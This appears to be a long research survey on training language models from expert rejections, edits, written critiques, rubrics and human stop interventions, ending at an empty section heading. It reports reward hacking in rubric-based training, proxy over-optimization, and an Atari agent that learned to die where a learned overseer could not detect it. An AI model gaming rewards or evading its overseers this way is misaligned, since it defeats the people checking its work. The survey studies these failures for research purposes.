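These training methods penalise a whole solution when its final answer is wrong, but much of that solution may be sound. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 long solutions, all with wrong final answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.0% to 41.7%. Training on the same number of correct solutions instead raised it to 52.8%, so most of that gain was available from solutions that a list of rejections would mark as bad. Long solutions often include checks and corrections that are worth imitating even when the final answer is wrong.

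Yang and colleagues then had two AI judges mark the correct steps inside wrong solutions, and halved the penalty for those steps. With a stronger starting model, this method averaged 63.3% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 61.3% when every step received the full penalty. Penalising the correct parts of a rejected example would be a worse problem with contracts. If a lawyer rejects a forty-clause agreement because of its liability cap, training on the rejection without the reason penalises the other thirty-nine clauses too.

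Choosing wrong work that is hard to distinguish from right work may also help. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. They rewarded it most when the final answer was wrong, the format was correct, and both a reward model and an AI judge rated the reasoning highly. They then used these solutions as the rejected half of preference pairs, with the target model's own correct solutions as the accepted half.

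Three models that had already been through reinforcement learning improved slightly further with this data. The average gain over seven tests was about half a point for two models and a quarter of a point for the third, less than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. Ordinary wrong solutions, collected by sampling, made all three models worse, and one model's average fell from 32.1 to 28.3. In an error analysis, the ordinary solutions mostly had obvious logical flaws, while the convincing ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within coherent reasoning. Experts are well placed to catch false facts and theorems, but the researchers needed an answer key to be sure that their convincing solutions were wrong.

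### Training when only the rejections are reliable

An expert's approval can be less reliable than their rejection. The hospital's lawyer may approve a contract after a quick look, but usually rejects one only after noticing something specific. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about safety data in *Negating Negatives*. Many of the preferred answers in the preference pairs they examined were harmful, so a model trained to copy them would learn to give harmful answers.

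Their method, D²O, discards the preferred answers and trains on the ones that people rejected, contrasting each with eleven answers that the model generated itself. The generated answers let the model move away from the rejected ones without losing its ability to write. The researchers tested D²O on Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, with about 14,000 rejected answers, and used reward models to score the results for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better).

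| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| DPO on the original pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 |
| D²O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| D²O without instructions for generating those answers | 1.09 | −12.45 |

D²O reduced harmfulness far more than DPO did, with a similar loss of helpfulness. But the last two rows weaken the claim that rejections were enough. Much of the improvement disappeared without the model's own answers, and almost all of it disappeared when the researchers kept those answers but removed the instructions for writing them. Some of those instructions told the model to behave morally, so it had written guidance on what good answers were like even though human reviewers supplied only rejections.

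*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Programming contests publish a few tests for each problem. A program that fails one is certainly wrong, but in the paper's samples, between a fifth and two thirds of the programs that passed were also wrong. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore teach a model to exploit the gaps in the tests.

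Their method, NOPO, penalises only the failures and has two safeguards. The penalty fades once an answer has become less probable than it was under the starting model. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts at that problem that passed. If two of eight attempts pass, each failure receives a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the model learns nothing from the problem, and in that case the failures don't show which answers should become more probable instead.

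Across five tests of programming, logic and mathematics, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 from 46.9% to 52.9%. A standard method that treated every pass as correct reached 48.9%, and Zhu and colleagues' method with reduced rewards reached 50.7%. This is the best evidence here for relying on rejections when acceptances are doubtful. But NOPO uses acceptances to decide how strongly to penalise, so it would learn nothing about a clause if the lawyer rejected every draft of it. Pass@16 also counts a problem as solved if any of sixteen attempts is correct, whereas a lawyer might have to read all sixteen drafts to find the good one.

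### Changing one half of a preference pair

The results so far favour rejections, at least as a supplement. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about preference pairs. They began with a theorem about the model that DPO would produce if training worked perfectly:

P_final(*y*) ∝ P_start(*y*) × (P_accepted(*y*) / P_rejected(*y*))^(1/β)

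For any output *y*, P_start is its probability under the starting model, and P_accepted and P_rejected are its frequencies among the accepted and rejected examples. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. An output becomes more probable if it is more common among accepted examples than among rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected examples come from the starting model, everything except P_accepted cancels, so the final model imitates the accepted examples.

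Suppose a model writes four liability clauses equally often. Clause A is what the lawyer wants, B is close to it, and C and D are bad. The accepted drafts are 68% A, 30% B, 1% C, and 1% D. Assume β = 1.

| Share of A, B, C and D among rejected drafts | How often the final model writes A |
|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 60%, 10% | 81% |
| 10%, 20%, 10%, 60% | 81% |
| 10%, 70%, 10%, 10% | 92% |

Whether the lawyer rejected mostly C or mostly D makes no difference to A, because the accepted drafts hardly ever contained either. Pan and colleagues have this situation in mind when they argue that the quality of rejected examples may matter little. Under the same formula, rejections can matter a good deal when they concern work that the expert sometimes accepts, as the last row shows. The theorem assumes that the two halves are independent, which is false for a redline because the lawyer's edit starts from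 the rejected draft.

The experiments support the researchers' conclusion more directly. The researchers collected five replies of different quality to each request in two public datasets and ranked them with a reward model. They then built sets of pairs in which one reply stayed the same while the other changed, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. These are the scores for the larger dataset on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's replies with a reference model's. The starting model scored 12.7.

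| Accepted reply | Rejected reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the accepted reply moved the score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected reply. In another test, the researchers kept the accepted replies the same and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. A version of DPO that always used the model's own latest output as the rejected reply scored 37.6, little better than the 35.8 from supervised fine-tuning on the accepted replies alone.

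That last comparison is weaker evidence about expert rejections than it seems, because the training treated everything the model wrote as rejected, good or bad, without anyone judging it. The reward model's rankings are also less informative than a lawyer's "no". A reply in the second-best tier may have nothing wrong with it, and marking such a reply as rejected teaches the model to avoid something good. "Salt water" is also a close alternative, but it is definitely the wrong answer to the question about compounds. This difference may explain why close alternatives helped most in Hamdan and Yuret's work but gave the lowest of the four scores when Pan and colleagues paired them with the best replies.

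### Likelihood displacement

Training on pairs of similar outputs carries another risk. DPO rewards a model for raising the ratio of the accepted output's probability to the rejected output's, and that ratio can rise while both probabilities fall. If the accepted output goes from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 1 to 10. This improves the DPO objective, but the model is now half as likely to write the accepted output, and the total probability of all other outputs has risen from 0.60 to 0.89.

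Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it with a single pair of one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the response to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". This can happen because the model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that partly reflects its meaning, and the training update follows the difference between the two words' vectors. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that meaning, and words whose vectors point in the remaining direction gain probability.

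The effect was more serious when the researchers trained models to refuse unsafe requests. The model generated two responses to each request, and if only one was a refusal, a judge model marked it as better. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. The models still became less safe after DPO. Their refusal rates on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

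To predict which pairs cause the problem, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the length of each output. If *H*₁ is the total for the accepted output and *H*₂ the total for the rejected one, their similarity score is

*H*₁ · *H*₂ − *H*₁ · *H*₁

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so the score is high when the model represents the two outputs similarly. In tests on two general preference datasets, accepted outputs lost more probability when the score was higher. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the loss. A clause in which a lawyer changed only one phrase therefore doesn't necessarily form a dangerous pair with the original, and a developer can calculate the pair's score before training.

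In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the accepted output, also prevented the fall but produced smaller gains.

Later work proposes remedies that discard less data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) presents MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs and introduces them in a planned order, called a *curriculum*. On Llama-3-8B, it did better than two methods that add a term to DPO to protect the accepted output. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its method, SquaredPO, roughly matched DPO on standard tests and reduced displacement, but the main evaluation used one model and one dataset. The paper also proves that any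 such penalty must meet a certain condition, but not that meeting it is enough. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes another revised training procedure for the same problem.

Removing similar pairs may not be enough to prevent displacement. In the experiments of *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training on one pair changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, which could also cause displacement. Displacement is likely to do the most damage where few outputs are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why DPO weakened mathematics and reasoning in several studies it cites. The same reason would apply to many contracts. If only a few liability clauses would protect the hospital, probability lost by one of them will probably go to a clause that would not.

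### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on who produced the rejected work. Zhu and colleagues penalised mistakes the model was currently making, so each penalty freed probability that could go to better solutions. In most of Pan and colleagues' experiments, other models had written the rejected replies. Training a model to avoid a bad reply it would almost never write does little to improve it. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with pairs containing the model's own rejected replies, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than they got from any change in the quality of the other models' rejected replies. When the accepted replies were poor, the same replacement added only 1.9 points. A developer should therefore prefer an expert's rejections of the current system's drafts to an archive of rejected work by junior lawyers or older systems.

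The model's prior knowledge matters at least as much. Mistral had already learned a lot of school science, and the Qwen models could already solve most MATH problems given enough attempts. In both cases the model could already produce the right answer, and learning what to avoid made it more likely to do so. If a model already writes the clause the lawyer wants in one draft out of five, rejecting the other four could be an effective way to teach it, but a single demonstration would help more if the model has never written that clause.

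The experiments also measured different things. Likra chooses among four options, so it only has to score the right one above the other three. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so anything that reduces errors should eventually help. The AI judge in AlpacaEval gives higher scores to replies that are more than acceptable, so the model benefits from seeing excellent work. Contract drafting has elements of all three, since some clauses are plainly wrong and others are adequate but could be much better. Rejections seem best suited to preventing the wrong clauses and demonstrations to improving the adequate ones, although no experiment here compared them on the same professional task.

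Almost none of the labels came from domain experts. Most came from answer keys and automatic tests, while Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank replies and Razin and colleagues used a judge model to label refusals. The main human labels, in the safety data that Duan and colleagues used, were general judgements about harmful answers. Unlike an answer key, experts also don't always give the same verdict on the same answer. Xu and colleagues came closest to using a fallible reviewer when they had a language model look for errors in its own solutions to olympiad problems. About 4% of the smaller model's rejections were mistaken, and it caught only one in eight of its wrong solutions. Training on those rejections raised its pass@16 from 73.8% to 75.3%, the smallest gain in that model's five tests.

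## Experiments that add a correction or a reason to the rejection

An expert who rejects a draft can also correct it and explain the mistake, which an answer key can't do. Researchers have trained models on corrections and on written reasons, usually with another AI system in the expert's place. Some of their experiments show how much the corrections or reasons add to a bare verdict.

### One redline, three kinds of training data

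The hospital lawyer's redline can serve as a demonstration, a preference pair or an edit cost. The edit cost is the size of the edit, and a model can learn to keep it low. The lawyer deleted one word ("total") from the 15-word liability clause and added six ("except for loss of patient data"), so the edit cost is 7/15, or 0.47. It doesn't measure how serious the fault was. Replacing "twelve months" with "sixty months" would raise the cap to five years' fees, but the edit cost would be only 0.07 because the edit changes only one word.

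Misra and colleagues worked out when each kind of training should succeed. Their theory depends on an assumption about how people edit. For any two versions of a text, *y* and *y′*,

P(user changes *y* to *y′*) / P(user changes *y′* to *y*) = P_ideal(*y′*) / P_ideal(*y*)

where P_ideal is a version's probability under the ideal model for that user. If that model would write the redlined clause four times as often as the original, the lawyer must be four times as likely to change the original into the redlined clause as to do the reverse. Under this assumption, edits follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so DPO can use them as preference pairs. Real editing may not fit it. A lawyer who would accept either version changes neither, and the left-hand side is then zero divided by zero.

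Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least a small chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible response in one edit. Editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's drafts and the ideal. If γ is 0.3, a model that imitates the edited texts could still have 70% of the gap left, however many of them it trains on. DPO avoids this limit because it learns that each edited text is better than its draft, without treating the edited text as ideal, but its pairs have to cover the kinds of text the model might write. Training on how much editing each draft needed should work best when that amount is easy to predict from the draft.

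The researchers tested the first two methods on writing emails and summarising articles. A language model played the user and edited each draft to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A "strong" user enforced the whole list, while a "weak" user enforced a random part of it each time. After training on 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries, each model wrote 200 new texts for the strong user. The table shows how much the strong user edited these texts on average, so lower is better.

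| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited texts (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

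In the last row, the system tried all three trained models on live requests and increasingly used whichever model's output needed the fewest edits. No method was best in every setting. As the theory predicted, fine-tuning on edited texts did worse when the edits were partial.

The methods in the second and fourth rows both trained on the corrected text, but the combined method also trained the model to prefer that text to the rejected draft. This lowered the cost in three of the four settings, and by more than half for summaries. Training on the pairs alone, with DPO, was unreliable. The models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repetition. Even then, DPO was worse than no training in one setting.

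Misra and colleagues did not run the cost-based method, which was hard to implement. No person edited anything. The pattern held when a different language model took the user's place at test time, but that model used the same kind of list, and real experts have no such list.

### Edits by professional writers

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove clichés, overwrought prose and similar faults. They trained reward models on 1,000 of the pairs of original and edited paragraphs, and got the best results when they also used a quality score for each version. On 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, the best model matched the human verdict 74.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o, which tended to prefer AI-written text.

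The reward model may owe part of its score to telling AI text from human text. In every training pair, an AI had written the rejected version and a person had edited the accepted one. On a dataset that pits AI text against human text, the reward model scored 99.8% and a commercial AI detector scored 100%. But the reward model picked the better of two human-written passages 67.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the detector. It had therefore learned something about quality from the edits that carried over to comparisons between human-written passages, which were absent from its training data. It did no better than chance (51.0%) at predicting which chatbot answers members of the public voted for.

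The researchers also used the edits to improve writing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a Llama model to find weak phrases and rewrite them as the writers had, generated 20 edited versions of each draft, and discarded any that the reward model scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each of 100 drafts. The version the reward model scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, one picked at random from the remaining edited versions 2.09, and the unedited draft 2.26. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the reward model to choose among the edited versions. Few experiments have had experts both supply the corrections and judge the outcome, so this is unusually good evidence that experts' edits can improve a system's output.

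### A contract study with 24 labelled revisions

Contract lawyers' judgements are harder to obtain. In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) built a system with Con Edison, the New York utility, to flag unacceptable changes to a contract and propose better ones. The company supplied 24 labelled examples, with six acceptable and six unacceptable revisions of each of two clauses.

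To get more examples, the researchers took 20 contracts with tracked edits from past negotiations. They counted a revised clause as unacceptable if someone had edited it again, and as acceptable if it differed from the company's template but nobody had edited it. This brought the total to 430 examples. The rule is crude, because it counts a typo fix as a rejection and a bad clause that a reviewer overlooked as an acceptance.

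A language model then wrote new revisions that imitated the real ones. The researchers discarded any whose label disagreed with those of the most similar real examples and kept about 27,000. A classifier trained on these correctly labelled 84.7% of the 430 real revisions. Labelling every revision acceptable would score 66.7%, and a language model without special training scored 65.7%. But the real revisions were used to generate and filter the synthetic ones, so 84.7% is probably too optimistic for new contracts. Most of the classifier's mistakes came when its confidence was low, which would make it easier to send doubtful clauses to a lawyer.

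Finally, the researchers used the classifier as a reward model to train the system that rewrites clauses. The share of acceptable rewrites rose from 67.5% to 81.9%, but they measured acceptability with the same classifier. The system therefore learned to write clauses that the classifier accepts, and the researchers did not report asking Con Edison's lawyers whether the clauses were better.

Other projects have tried to get around the shortage. For *ACORD* (2025), legal experts rated contract clauses from one to five stars as answers to 114 search queries, producing more than 126,000 rated query-clause pairs. Star ratings are quick to give but include no correction or reason, and these ratings depended largely on each lawyer's experience and industry. For *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a language model for Japanese law, researchers took 322 sound clauses from government model contracts, added one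 of 26 one-sided terms to each, such as unlimited liability for one party, and listed the points a reviewer should raise. This method produces nearly acceptable clauses with a known fault and reason for rejection, but it covers only faults that somebody has already thought of. The model still raised only 24% of the expected points when it reviewed contracts kept out of training.

### Written reasons compared with scores

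An expert's reason for correcting one draft may also apply to many others. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written feedback could reduce the number of drafts an expert has to read. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger model, a version of Claude Opus, stood in for the expert and gave each piece a written critique and a score out of 100. The critiques included praise as well as objections because the researchers had asked for both.

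A human expert could not grade every piece that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Ye and Benton therefore used a *proxy*, a reward model about as capable as the model in training. In their most successful method,

1. the expert critiques a first batch of work, and the researchers fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the critiques and scores;
2. the writing model trains for a few hundred steps on the proxy's scores;
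3. the expert critiques a fresh batch, the researchers update the proxy, and training continues.

The updates are needed because of *over-optimization*, in which the writing model comes to produce kinds of work that the proxy overrates, and the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall.

For comparison, the researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 graded pieces. After this training, the expert scored the stories 39 points higher and the research plans 18 points higher. The table shows how much of that gain each kind of proxy recovered and how much less expert feedback it needed.

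| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on the expert's critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times less feedback | up to 35%, with 30 times less |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times less | 100% |

The smallest fine-tuning set for stories began with 3,000 critiques and grew by 1,500 at each update. If a person needed 15 minutes for each critique, the first 3,000 would take 750 hours.

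Ye and Benton then tested the scores and critiques separately. A proxy trained on scores alone, with as much data as the largest set of critiques, was much less robust, and over-optimization began within 200 steps after every update. A proxy trained on critiques without scores recovered about 80% of the gain for stories, the same as one trained on both. This is encouraging for experts who would rather explain an objection than score it. But the score-only proxy gave its score directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so some of their advantage may come from reasoning before grading rather than from the expert's critiques.

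The researchers tested whether it matters which drafts an expert critiques. They selected the drafts on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most, where a human expert would be most likely to override the system. With critiques of these drafts in its instructions, the proxy matched the expert no better than with critiques of randomly chosen drafts. However, each set of instructions drew on only five or ten critiques, so careful selection might still help when there is room for more.

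### Turning objections into a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each, that a language model can use to grade work. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sort criteria into four types: essential, important, optional, and *pitfall*, which is a common mistake to avoid. An expert's objection fits naturally into the last type. This is a possible rubric for the hospital's liability clause, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used:

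| Criterion | Type | Weight | Original draft | Redlined clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits ordinary liability to a definite sum | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| States the period for which fees count | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids applying the ordinary cap to lost patient data | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. The redlined clause gets 2.9/2.9, or 1. The original draft, which the lawyer would never sign, still gets 2.0/2.9, or 0.69, because a weighted sum allows good features to make up for a fatal fault. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the AI judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, so that one fault could outweigh everything else.

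Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Fine-tuning on expert answers produced 20.4%, while reinforcement learning with physicians' rubrics produced 34.8%. But reinforcement learning with an AI judge that compared each reply with a reference answer reached 31.7%, so most of the difference may come from the training method rather than the rubrics. The test also used the same kind of criteria as the rubric training.

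The model scored 37.2% whether or not its training rubrics included pitfalls. A language model had written these pitfalls, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it could not anticipate the trained model's most common or serious mistakes, because doing so often takes human expertise. An expert who has just rejected one of the model's drafts can describe a mistake the model has already made, without having to anticipate it. The researchers did not test pitfalls collected in that way.

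There is evidence that rubrics need better criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,956 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The researchers also trained a model on medical rubrics, using an accurate AI grader. Three AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's for 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

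The model had apparently learned to add whatever might earn a point. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, and they propose adding specific negative criteria as a next step. They also argue that the good features of an answer are easier to list than all the ways it can mislead, which is nearly the opposite of Cheng's claim that prohibitions are finite. If they are right, no expert could write a complete list of pitfalls in advance, but experts could keep adding to the list by rejecting answers as the model makes new kinds of mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead tries leaving out a random selection of the existing criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on satisfying the same ones every time.

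### A rubric from about a hundred expert judgements

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard built a rubric directly from experts' explanations. Their system rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites by whether the search found documents that answered the question, and explained each grade. The explanations covered four points, which became the criteria: the rewrite should keep the user's intention (weight 0.35), keep names and other key details (0.25), be specific (0.25) and be well formed (0.15). Before training, the researchers checked that an AI judge using this rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had.

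A graded reward has an advantage over a plain yes or no in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in all these rubric experiments. GRPO compares several attempts at the same request and learns only from differences between their rewards. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43), and the model will learn nothing from them if the reward is only yes or no. A rubric can still score one failed attempt higher than the others for coming closer.

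Bansal and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with different rewards and measured how often the top three search results included a passage containing the answer.

| Reward | Answer in top three | Groups of attempts with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Success or failure of the search | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search result | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search result and experts' rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

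The graded search result accounted for nearly all the extra differences between attempts, but only the versions with the rubric did better than leaving the question unchanged. Two AI judges that had no part in training also gave the final answers slightly higher marks. The gain from about 100 explained judgements was roughly two percentage points.

The experiment does not show how much of that gain required experts. The researchers did not compare the rubric with one written by a non-specialist, and "keep the user's intention" is advice many people could give. They also tested the system on general-knowledge questions from a public dataset, where knowledge of finance could not help.

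A Scale AI blog post describes a rubric for legal analysis whose criteria include pitfalls. After training on 51 cases, a small Qwen model scored 79.49%, compared with 71.79% before training and 76.92% for GPT-4.1. These percentages correspond to 31, 28 and 30 correct answers out of 39, so the trained model beat GPT-4.1 by one case.

### Recovering reasons that nobody wrote down

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, an OpenAI method that derives a rubric from the verdicts of a reward model already fitted to people's choices. One language model proposes rubrics, another uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics whose verdicts best match the reward model's.

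ARGO was applied to two reward models, one fitted to choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other to choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for ordinary users put concrete results first, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. Judging by this rubric, the reward model penalised excessive caution and favoured answers that accepted the user's premise. The policy experts' rubric penalised invented details, long lists of options, and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. It favoured refusals shorter than 60 words.

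Both groups had only chosen between answers, so logs of their choices would have looked much the same. Training on the first group's log would push a model towards confident guessing, while training on the second group's would push it towards admitting uncertainty. The two groups saw different requests and answers, so the comparison is not a clean test of expertise. The experts' knowledge was also of one company's rules rather than of a profession, which would be broader.

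Rubrics fitted to the reward model for ordinary users reached about 76% accuracy, versus about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out inconsistent choices, much as Goldberg's formulas did for the psychologists. If accuracy means agreement with the reward model, as it does elsewhere in their article, the rubrics fitted to that model also had the advantage of being scored against it.

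ARGO's early rubrics for the policy experts handled fatal faults with "gates", which capped an answer's total score if it contained something serious, such as a made-up citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these gates, which had been easy to misapply, and matched the reward model better. But the match was measured by agreement about which of two answers was better. A gate would be more useful for deciding whether either answer was acceptable, and a reward model fitted to pairs can't provide the threshold for that.

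Sodhi and colleagues have not yet shown that editing a recovered rubric and training a model on the edited version would change the model's behaviour as intended. Until someone shows this, ARGO is better suited to auditing what a set of rejections would teach than to correcting it.

### Whether the stated reason has to be the real one

Psychologists have good reason to doubt that people's explanations identify what caused their judgements. A recovered rubric doesn't remove this doubt, because different rubrics might reproduce the same verdicts equally well. Training may still work without identifying the true cause.

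Chakrabarty and colleagues used edits by writers who had not recorded their reasons, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent some, using a few explanations by two professional writers as examples. Adding the invented reasons to the training data raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 57.6% to 70.2%. The gain was much larger on one set of long texts (from 45.1% to 80.5%) than on new examples of the writers' own edits (from 71.7% to 74.9%).

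Invented reasons can also be wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique did not match a human annotator's in 26% of cases, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure was 34%. The paper counted these critiques as flawed, but some may have made a valid point that the annotator overlooked.

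Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model that earned a bonus for making the same main points as the human critique, but only if it also chose the right answer. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The benefit was larger when the researchers used the reward model to train a second model. Averaged over four AI judges, the second model's answers won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4% against those of a model trained without human critiques. This is direct evidence that human reasons can improve a model's answers beyond what verdicts alone achieve. Nobody checked, however, whether the reasons the annotators gave were the true causes of their choices.

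To be useful for training, then, a reason has to help identify faults in other drafts, and a developer can check this without knowing what the expert was thinking. As in Bansal and colleagues' test of their rubric, the developer can give a judge only the stated reasons and see whether it reproduces the expert's verdicts on work it has not seen. That work has to be varied, because the test can't separate two faults that always occur together. Suppose the hospital's lawyer cites a low cap as the reason for rejecting a contract, but accepts low caps in contracts that involve no patient data. The judge would reject contracts that the lawyer had approved, and the developer could add an exception, as a pathologist does with ripple-down rules.

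## Experiments in which a person stops the system

A person supervising a robot can reject its behaviour halfway through a task by pressing a stop button or taking the controls, whereas in most of the experiments so far someone judged finished work. Taking the controls records both a bare rejection, at the moment of the takeover, and a demonstration, in the person's next few seconds of steering. Researchers can train one robot on the rejections and another on the demonstrations, which compares the two more directly than the work on language models does.

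### Blocking disastrous moves in Atari games

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so an agent normally has to do something harmful before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a human supervisor could prevent the harm altogether. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

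1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic move, the researcher blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict which moves the person would block. They set its threshold low, because blocking a safe move did much less harm than missing a catastrophic one.
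3. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one the researchers had rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

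Even when a system predicts a person's rejections almost perfectly, the agent it supervises may not fully learn to avoid the rejected actions. In Pong, the trained agent still attempted a catastrophic move about once in 80 games, and only the Blocker prevented it. Once an agent has learned to avoid a mistake, it stops seeing examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. When the researchers removed the blocking and relied on large penalties instead, the catastrophes never stopped.

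Road Runner was the game in which the Blocker did not prevent all deaths. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level and collect more points, so it was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it found a way to die undetected in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. This cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level and a fiftieth of the rate without supervision, but the agent still sometimes died.

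Saunders and colleagues also worked out what the human labour would cost elsewhere. The time needed is

seconds per frame × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. After the agent learned to avoid the catastrophe, attempts became so rare that the middle number rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

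These were small networks that began with no knowledge of the games, so the figures don't show how many examples a current model would need. Later work in robotics kept the human supervisor and made more use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), a robotics paper, returns to automating the supervisor. It trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with human takeover as a fallback.

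### Penalising the stop or copying the takeover

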